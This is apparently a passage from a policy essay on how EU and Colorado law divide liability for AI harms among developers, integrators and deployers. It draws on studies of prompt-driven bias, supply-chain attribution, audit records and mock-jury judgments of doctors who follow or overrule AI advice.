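- a firm fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered;
- the tool broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
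- the injury came from an obvious malfunction in normal use.

If the tool was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. If technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, she may have to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The firms can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements should help her establish a defect, but those requirements start in December 2027 at the earliest. If she was hurt before then, she would have to rely on other safety rules, such as those for medical devices. She normally has three years to sue from when she learns of the injury, the defect and the firm responsible, but the AI Act only requires the hospital to keep logs for six months. Unless another law requires the hospital to keep them longer, the record of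 what the tool did that night might be gone by the time she sues.

### Dividing the €400,000

Suppose the court finds two defects. An overnight update made the developer's model skip symptoms near the end of long notes, and the integrator's fine-tuning caused the model to treat jaw pain as a dental problem. The developer can't escape liability by showing that its model was sound when first sold, because it controlled the update. A component maker has a defence if the defect is due to the design of the finished product, so the developer would not be liable if the fine-tuning were the only defect.

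The firms are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim the whole €400,000 from either firm. If the integrator has only €150,000 in insurance and assets, she can collect the other €250,000 from the developer. If the developer is outside the EU, she may also be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

The firms cannot limit by contract what they owe her, but the directive largely leaves the final division of liability between them to national law. If the integrator pays the full €400,000 and the court considers both firms equally at fault, the integrator would normally recover €200,000 from the developer. If their contract validly caps the developer's liability at €30,000, the integrator bears €370,000.

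The directive expressly lets a manufacturer give up its claim against a supplier of defective software if that supplier is a very small or small company. This would help the integrator if a larger firm built the triage tool into a patient monitor. The rule's effect on a large developer's cap is less clear, and courts in different countries may disagree about it.

The directive does not cover non-commercial open-source software. If the integrator had built its tool on a model that volunteers published for free, the patient could sue the integrator but not the volunteers. A company that publishes a model as part of its business might not qualify for this exemption.

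### Harms that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own, so it would not cover Moffatt's plane fare, Mobley's job rejections or the hip patient's $18,000 bill.

The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 could have helped some of these people. If a firm had broken a rule designed to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the harm. The directive would not have made firms strictly liable. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

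Teichmann argues that the AI Act and the liability laws together "close the accountability loop", because the Act sets the duties and the liability laws turn a breach into compensation. His argument relied partly on the withdrawn proposal. The Product Liability Directive does much of what he describes for physical injuries. But someone who loses a job or a loan still has to rely on national law, data protection law or the EU's rules against discrimination.

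### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's first AI law dealt mainly with discrimination. It required both developers and deployers to take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as housing, employment and health care, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Colorado Presses Pause on Its AI Act* (2025).

Developers had to tell deployers about a system's uses, training data and risks. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact, and tell people when the system contributed to an important decision about them. Both had to report any discrimination they discovered to the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the law. The Colorado Sun (2025) put the maximum fine at $20,000 per violation.

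Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Senate Delays AI Bias Law After Overhaul Talks Fail* (2025) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 on the understanding that lawmakers would revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Their first attempt failed in spring 2025. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, critics still thought the act covered too many decisions, the required monitoring for discrimination was technically infeasible, and the notices were too intrusive.

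### The dispute over joint liability

Lawmakers tried again in a special session that August. The act's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, introduced a bill that would have made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable for discrimination. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* describes the bill as the product of months of negotiation between industry and supporters of consumer protection. Leading Democrats thought they had a deal on Sunday 24 August, but by Monday it was falling apart, mainly over liability.

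The Colorado Sun reported that Rodriguez said businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had all come together, but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". His fellow sponsor Brianna Titone said of tech companies, "They don't want to be responsible." Joint liability would have helped applicants who could not tell whether the software or the employer was to blame. It would also have made developers pay some of the cost, so some deployers might have supported it.

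Developers objected that they could be liable for discrimination against people they never dealt with. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that technology leaders warned that AI development could leave Colorado because no other American jurisdiction had such a provision. Not all business groups supported the bill. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the liability provision "harmful", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025).

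With no agreement, the legislature postponed the 2024 act until 30 June 2026. Titone withdrew her sponsorship and urged colleagues to vote against the delay.

### The lawsuit and the new law

In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk’s xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the case as a conflict between developers' free speech and the regulation of discrimination. The Justice Department joined xAI's side. It argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

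The court did not decide who was right. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request to block the act. Both sides had asked for a pause because the legislature might replace the act. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* adds that xAI would not make that request until the attorney general had finished writing rules.

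Rodriguez and others then introduced a replacement on 1 May, the Senate passed the final version 34–1 on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Rodriguez told CBS News (2026) that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of" his time with the first act.

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. That removes much of what xAI had challenged. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the pending lawsuit could still delay the new law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

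The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), still divides duties by role. Developers must tell deployers a system's intended uses, known limitations and types of training data, and how people should review its output. They must also give notice of updates likely to affect its results, which would help a vendor or employer whose scores changed suddenly.

Deployers must tell people that such a system is in use. If the system contributes to an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, correct wrong data and request a human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision and must not simply accept the system's output. But deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

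As before, only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, if he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must normally give the firm 60 days to correct it before taking enforcement action.

### How Colorado now divides the blame

People can still sue for discrimination under existing law, and the new act requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers. Suppose a rejected job applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the vendor that sold the screening tool 30%. If the employer is bankrupt, the applicant can probably collect only $30,000. Under the 2025 proposal, she could have collected the full $100,000 from the vendor. The new act creates no joint and several liability, though it leaves in place any that existing law allows.

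A developer is liable under this section only if the deployer used its system as the developer had intended, advertised or agreed. A vendor that sold a tool for sorting invoices would not be liable if an employer used it to sort job applicants.

The act also restricts indemnities, which the EU's directive largely leaves to national law. Clauses that shift the cost of a firm's own part in discrimination are void, so a contract can't make the employer cover the vendor's $30,000 or the vendor cover the employer's $70,000. The vendor can keep its indemnity if the employer used the tool for something it was not sold for and the vendor had supplied the required information. Either firm can still buy insurance. Using AI is no excuse for breaking other laws, as under California's AB 316.

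Most of this would do little to help the heart patient if she lived in Colorado. The act exempts hospitals and their data-handling suppliers from most of its duties, except for employment decisions. It also exempts medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees. The hospital would only have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with more detail if a system decided who qualified for financial help. The patient would have to sue under ordinary malpractice or product liability law, including the American rules on component suppliers.

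### The argument over Colorado's rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the day the law takes effect. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents both businesses that build AI and businesses that use it. He wants firms to have at least twelve months after the final rules are published before they must comply with them. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replies that the promise is not binding. He also says that nobody has estimated what the rules will cost.

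He also thinks the draft goes beyond the law in deciding when software has materially influenced a decision. The definition matters because a deployer has no duties under the act if a person made the decision and the software's contribution was trivial. Too narrow a definition could let an employer rank 1,000 applicants by computer and claim that its recruiter decided, while too broad a definition might require a firm to send explanations for decisions in which the software did little more than organize the file.

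The privacy organisation EPIC, by contrast, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules. EPIC also testified at the public hearing in October. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) considers the new law narrower than the old one but still important in practice, especially as California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day.

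### Gaps between the roles

Laws like these work best when each firm fits one role. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) finds that real AI value chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the AI Act allow for. For example, a firm that only fine-tunes a model is hard to place in one role.

Teichmann proposes four principles for dividing duties: who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it, and who benefits. He believes they stop firms from avoiding responsibility by blaming one another. These are useful questions, but the answers can be different firms. The hospital benefits if the triage tool saves nurses' time, the integrator could best foresee trouble with heart patients, and only the developer can repair the underlying model. Since Teichmann does not rank the principles, each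 firm could emphasise the one that favours it.

Firms can also each meet their own duties and still cause harm together. The developer might accurately describe its model's limits, the integrator might test the tool thoroughly on complete notes, and the hospital might follow the instructions. If the hospital's nurses write hurried notes at night and the model handles them badly, it may be that no one has broken a duty. The heart patient may still get compensation under the Product Liability Directive, because she only has to show that the tool was defective. An applicant who lost out on a job in a similar way would have no such claim in the EU.

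Both systems also give developers a reason to rule out risky uses or avoid learning about them. In the EU, the maker of a general chatbot can avoid having to help a new provider by ruling out high-risk uses in advance. In Colorado, a firm that makes a component is not a developer under the act if it did not actually know that someone had built the component into a decision-making system. A firm that asks its customers what they are doing may therefore take on duties that competitors avoid by not asking. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by counting what a developer should have known, at least when it runs the model itself and can see how customers use it.

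Better contracts would help information flow. Teichmann recommends standard clauses requiring developers to warn customers about newly discovered risks and help fix them. The amended Article 25 allows the Commission's AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. These would at least show a company with 12 employees what to ask for, though a large developer could still refuse them.

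## Experiments on finding the layer at fault and on whom jurors blame

Colorado courts will have to divide the fault for a discriminatory decision between developers and deployers once the state's new law takes effect. This works only if someone can tell which firm's part of the system caused the harm. Experiments suggest that this is often hard, because models and instructions from different firms interact. The person who made the final decision is much easier to identify, and researchers have used mock juries to study when people blame that person.

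### Instructions from several firms

Both the developer and the integrator can give a model standing instructions, and neither necessarily sees the other's. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested how much the position of a piece of information in these instructions matters. They used six models from 2024, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

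The researchers told each model that its user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists or people with a chronic illness. This information came either in the system prompt, where an integrator would put it, or in the user's own message. The model then had to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups.

A separate program scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. For each group described, the researchers took the gap between the most and least negative versions, then averaged these gaps. A large average means that the model's descriptions depended heavily on whom it thought it was addressing. The table shows how much the average rose when the user's identity was in the system prompt:

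| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5) | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |

When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, for example, the larger Claude model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation's values. It described centrists neutrally when users called themselves nationalists.

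Where the identity was stated may not explain the whole difference, because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Still, an integrator could easily add such an instruction to make an app friendlier, without expecting it to change how the app describes other people.

The researchers also asked the models to rank the options in 40 decisions, such as which of four patients should get an organ first. With five of the six models, stating the user's identity in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the usual ones than stating it in the user's message. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs of patients and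 disagree on one, so Kendall's tau, the measure the researchers used, is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones. When the prompts only hinted at the user's identity through tastes and habits, the larger models' rankings instead shifted more when the hints were in the user's message.

Neumann and colleagues argue that a firm whose product shows bias cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier one or a combination of the two. They had the same difficulty because they could not see the developers' hidden instructions.

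An invented test of the hip-fracture tool shows why a combination is so hard to detect. The developer's hidden instruction tells the model to be brief, and the vendor's tells it to begin with what the patient can do. With both in place, the summary often ends before it reaches what she cannot do. The table shows the results for the same 100 files:

| Developer's instruction | Vendor's instruction | Wrongful refusals |
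|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 10 |
| On | Off | 10 |
| Off | On | 10 |
| On | On | 30 |

Neither instruction does any harm alone, but together they raise wrongful refusals from 10 to 30. The vendor can switch off only its own instruction. When it does, wrongful refusals fall to 10, so its instruction seems to have caused all 20 extra mistakes. The developer would get the same result by switching off its own. Only someone who can test all four combinations will find that the harm comes from the two instructions together. Testing gets harder as the system grows, since ten components that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations.

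Even a complete test would show only that the two instructions caused the harm together. To decide who should pay, a court would still have to ask which firm should have foreseen this.

### A supply chain as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, describe these connections as a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a model or dataset, and an arrow leads from it to anything built from it or using its output. One of their examples is a tool for hiring:

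scanning software → text extractor → candidate scorer → hiring tool

The scanning software turns a picture of a CV into text. The extractor picks out facts such as years of experience, the scorer predicts how good the candidate is, and the hiring tool makes a recommendation. The scorer is the hiring tool's "parent", and all three earlier components are its "ancestors".

Suppose the scanning software misreads faint print and records a candidate's nine years of experience as zero. The scorer works correctly on the facts it receives and gives a low score. The hiring tool's maker sees only that score and may not know that another company did the scanning. Someone with access to every step could still find the mistake by working backwards and reading what each program passed on.

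This doesn't work when one firm fine-tunes another's model, because the original model and the new data no longer exist as separate parts. Hopkins and colleagues compare separable components to Lego bricks and fine-tuned models to a blended soup. Different combinations of original model and new data could have produced the same behaviour, so examining the finished model may not reveal which of the two was at fault.

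The graph can also contain loops. An app might use a language model to write articles, which the model's developer collects from the internet to train its next model. A mistake that began in the app could then become part of the developer's product.

### Errors in explanations

Hopkins and colleagues also studied what happens when an employer has to explain a rejection but can't examine its suppliers' models. In their setting, each firm estimates how much a small change in its model's input would change the output, then passes this estimate along the chain. The firms multiply the estimates together.

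Suppose, in the hiring example, that an extra year of experience adds 2 points to the extractor's result, each extractor point adds 3 to the candidate's score, and each point of score adds 0.5 to the final recommendation. An extra year then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 points to the recommendation. If each firm overestimates its own effect by 10%, the combined estimate is 3.99, a third too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but Hopkins and colleagues proved that the expected squared error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

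They then simulated chains of small neural networks, running 50 trials with 100 cases in each, and compared the combined explanations with ones calculated from the entire chain. The two differed more when the chain was longer or each model had more suppliers. People who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about themselves to get a different decision. For example, a rejected applicant might spend a year on a course that has little effect on the real system's decision.

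The networks were far simpler than language models, so the errors in real products may differ in size. The employer could also avoid the problem by sending many slightly altered applications through the whole chain. Hopkins and colleagues expect that most firms won't, because one explanation can take hundreds or thousands of requests. At an assumed cent per request, an explanation that takes 1,000 requests costs $10. That is cheap for a dispute over an $18,000 rehabilitation bill, but explaining a million job rejections this way would cost $10 million.

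Another of their experiments tested how a developer's choices restrict the firms that build on its model. They trained more than 10,000 image models to tell water birds from land birds. Water birds usually appeared in front of water, so a model could rely on the background instead of the bird. The researchers used the background as a stand-in for a person's race or sex, which should not affect the answer.

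Researchers trained the original models under fairness rules of varying strictness and then fine-tuned them under further rules. The stricter the original rule, the more accuracy the later models lost to reach a given level of fairness. The original rule also mattered more than the later one, partly because fine-tuning changed only the last layer of each model, which left little room to depart from the original. But many integrators also make only small changes, so an integrator with an inaccurate product might be right to blame a choice the developer made for good reasons.

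### Tracing bias in hiring

Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed research on hiring software and the rules in the EU, New York City and Colorado, but did not run an experiment. They use the term "attribution convolution" for cases where discrimination is evident but nobody can identify the component that caused it. Even if someone identifies the component, the firm legally required to correct the problem may be unable to. An employer can't change its vendor's model, and the vendor has no control over the employer's cutoff score for rejecting applicants.

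Changes over time make tracing harder still. Suppose an employer starts rejecting more older applicants in the same month that its vendor updates the software and it begins advertising a different kind of job. Without dated records, the employer can't tell which change was responsible.

New York City's law on hiring software requires only the employer to investigate. Since July 2023, employers there have had to get a yearly bias audit of the software they use and publish a summary. Vendors have no duties under the law, so they can cite trade secrets and refuse to take part. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had posted the required reports.

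They recommend that auditors test components both separately and together, before use and at least quarterly afterwards. Contracts should state which firm will correct which kind of fault, by when and at whose expense. They also argue that even if every firm cooperated fully, no single firm could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too pessimistic. If the firms gave an auditor their records and working copies of their components, the auditor could run the kind of test that the vendor in the hip-fracture example could not run.

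### Which records would help

Sharma and Molamohammadi want firms to log the software version behind each decision, the settings and thresholds in force, the dates of updates and any case where staff overruled the system. For a product built on a language model, the records would also need to include prompts and tool calls, which are a model's requests to other programs, such as a database search. The work could be divided like this:

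| Record | Who would keep it | What it could reveal | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version behind each decision | The developer supplies an identifier and the integrator stores it | Whether an update changed the result | The developer has to preserve old versions |
| System prompts, with dates | Each firm keeps its own | Whether instructions conflicted | Trade secrets |
| Requests, outputs and tool calls | The integrator | What information the model had and what it did | Privacy of patients or applicants |
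| Change notices | The developer and integrator send them and the deployer files them | Why scores suddenly moved | Cost, if updates are frequent |
| Thresholds and staff decisions | The deployer | Whether a setting or a person caused the refusal | Surveillance of employees |
| Tests of each part and of the whole | Each firm for its part, and the integrator for the finished product | Faults that appear only in combination | Opponents could use them in court |

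An investigator could use these records to try to reproduce the refusal that the hip patient received. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so one repetition proves little. Suppose the investigator runs the patient's file 100 times through each of two model versions, and gets 80 refusals from the version the insurer used and 30 from the previous one. The update is then a likely cause, and the investigator can examine what it changed. But this comparison is impossible if the developer has deleted the previous version.

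Systems of several AI agents need more detailed records. Suppose one agent summarises the patient's notes, another looks up the coverage rules and a third writes the decision letter, which cites a rule that expired last year. The log of tool calls might show that the second agent's search returned an old document. The investigator could swap in the current document and rerun the remaining steps. If the third agent still refuses to cover the stay, the old document was not the only problem.

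Concerns about trade secrets are manageable. The developer could keep its prompt private but give the vendor a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. In a dispute, the developer would show the prompt to an independent expert instead of the vendor, and the expert could use the code to check that it was the original.

Privacy is harder to protect because the useful records are often the sensitive ones. The insurer could keep the medical file and give the other firms only a case number. It could delete the file once the time for appeals and lawsuits had passed, but the six months for which the EU's AI Act requires hospitals to keep logs would often be too short. Removing too much data can also make a claim difficult to prove. In Mobley's case against Workday, which alleges age discrimination, the company says that the plaintiffs' data contains no ages.

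### Doctors who overrule the AI

The staff member who approves a decision usually leaves the clearest record, a signature. Several experiments have tested how people judge doctors in that position.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in an invented malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either bleeding in a stroke patient's brain or signs of lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, gives the exact figure for the last row:

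| What the jurors learned | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors heard its error rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed but the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

Each group had only about 130 people, so the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance. The rise to 72.9% is much too large to be chance. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the AI had found the cancer.

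AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes two kinds of error rate. When the AI had also missed the problem, some jurors heard that only 1% of the scans it cleared contained an abnormality. This makes the radiologist look better, because a bleed that such a reliable system missed was probably hard to see. When the AI had found the problem, some jurors heard that half its alarms were false. Bettelheim reports that hearing error rates made jurors less likely to rule against the doctor. A radiologist can use this defence only if the vendor has measured and disclosed the error rate.

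Bernstein also worries that doctors will order unnecessary tests to protect themselves. If a radiologist orders another scan after every alarm from an AI system, and half the alarms are false, half of those scans will be unnecessary.

His group's next experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested the brain bleed case again, with 282 people. The AI had found the bleed, and the radiologist had missed it after examining the scan once or twice. AJMC (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had looked once, and 74 of 140 (53%) did when the radiologist had looked twice. The mistake and the injury were the same, so the jurors were apparently judging how much care the radiologist had taken. A hospital that leaves no time for a second look therefore makes mistakes more likely and weakens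 its radiologists' defence.

### When following the AI is safer

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment about a fictional doctor treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The doctor either accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

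Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany in 2023 and 2024. They included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, whereas a lay jury commonly decides the American malpractice cases that go to trial. The average ratings were:

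| AI recommended | Doctor gave | US public, 2020 (1,356 people) | US public, 2023 (1,202) | German public (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose | Unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

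(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

In every group, the doctor who rejected the AI's advice and gave an unusual dose got the lowest rating, which is unsurprising because this doctor ignored both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the standard dose is more informative. In 2020, Americans rated this decision 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended something else, a gap of 1.22 points. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to 0.42. Among German doctors it was 0.24, small enough to be chance.

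So giving standard treatment does not fully protect an American doctor who overrules an AI system. The effect may be weakening, perhaps because people had become more used to AI and its mistakes by 2023. But the two American samples may not be fully comparable, because they came from different recruitment companies and excluded many people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

Real trials also differ from these experiments because jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case before deciding. Tobia and colleagues point out that many more cases settle than reach a jury.

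If these attitudes extend to insurance, they could weaken human review. Suppose the hip-fracture tool recommends refusal and the insurer's doctor disagrees. Approving the stay is unlikely to bring a lawsuit, but it costs the insurer money. If the doctor signs the refusal instead, jurors may consider it reasonable because the tool recommended it. The doctor's legal risk would be greatest when refusing a stay that the tool had recommended approving. The law would then give the doctor little reason to challenge a wrongful refusal, the mistake that review most needs to catch.

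### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the firms behind it. The insurer's doctor with four minutes per file would be an example if everyone blamed the doctor for signing without examining the tool's role.

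The mock-jury experiments support only part of this idea. They asked only about the doctor, so participants had no chance to blame the hospital or the vendor. The doctors also had real control over the decision. The radiologist who overruled a correct warning made an ordinary human mistake, and it is reasonable to blame the radiologist for it. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants judged doctors who followed harmful AI advice about as leniently as doctors who rejected the AI's advice, or more leniently. If people simply transferred the machine's blame to the doctor, we would expect them to judge the doctors who followed the advice more harshly.

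According to Bettelheim, researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote in 2025 that people consistently consider doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They argue that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people think the operator controls the technology.

A better test would vary how much control the doctor had. Half the participants would read that the doctor had four minutes and risked discipline for disagreeing with the AI, and the other half that the doctor had plenty of time and was completely free to disagree. Everyone would then divide 100 points of blame among the doctor, the hospital, the vendor and the developer. If the doctor's share were about the same in both groups, that would be strong evidence for a moral crumple zone.

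The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, wants firms to take more of the responsibility for clinical AI. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the association has proposed separate duties for doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. It also wants laws that protect doctors from liability when AI products harm patients, and that require AI companies to carry insurance and disclose how well their products perform. Disclosure would help doctors defend themselves and choose better products. But if patients could no longer sue the doctor, they would depend more on proving that a supplier was at fault, and suppliers hold most of the records patients would need to do so.
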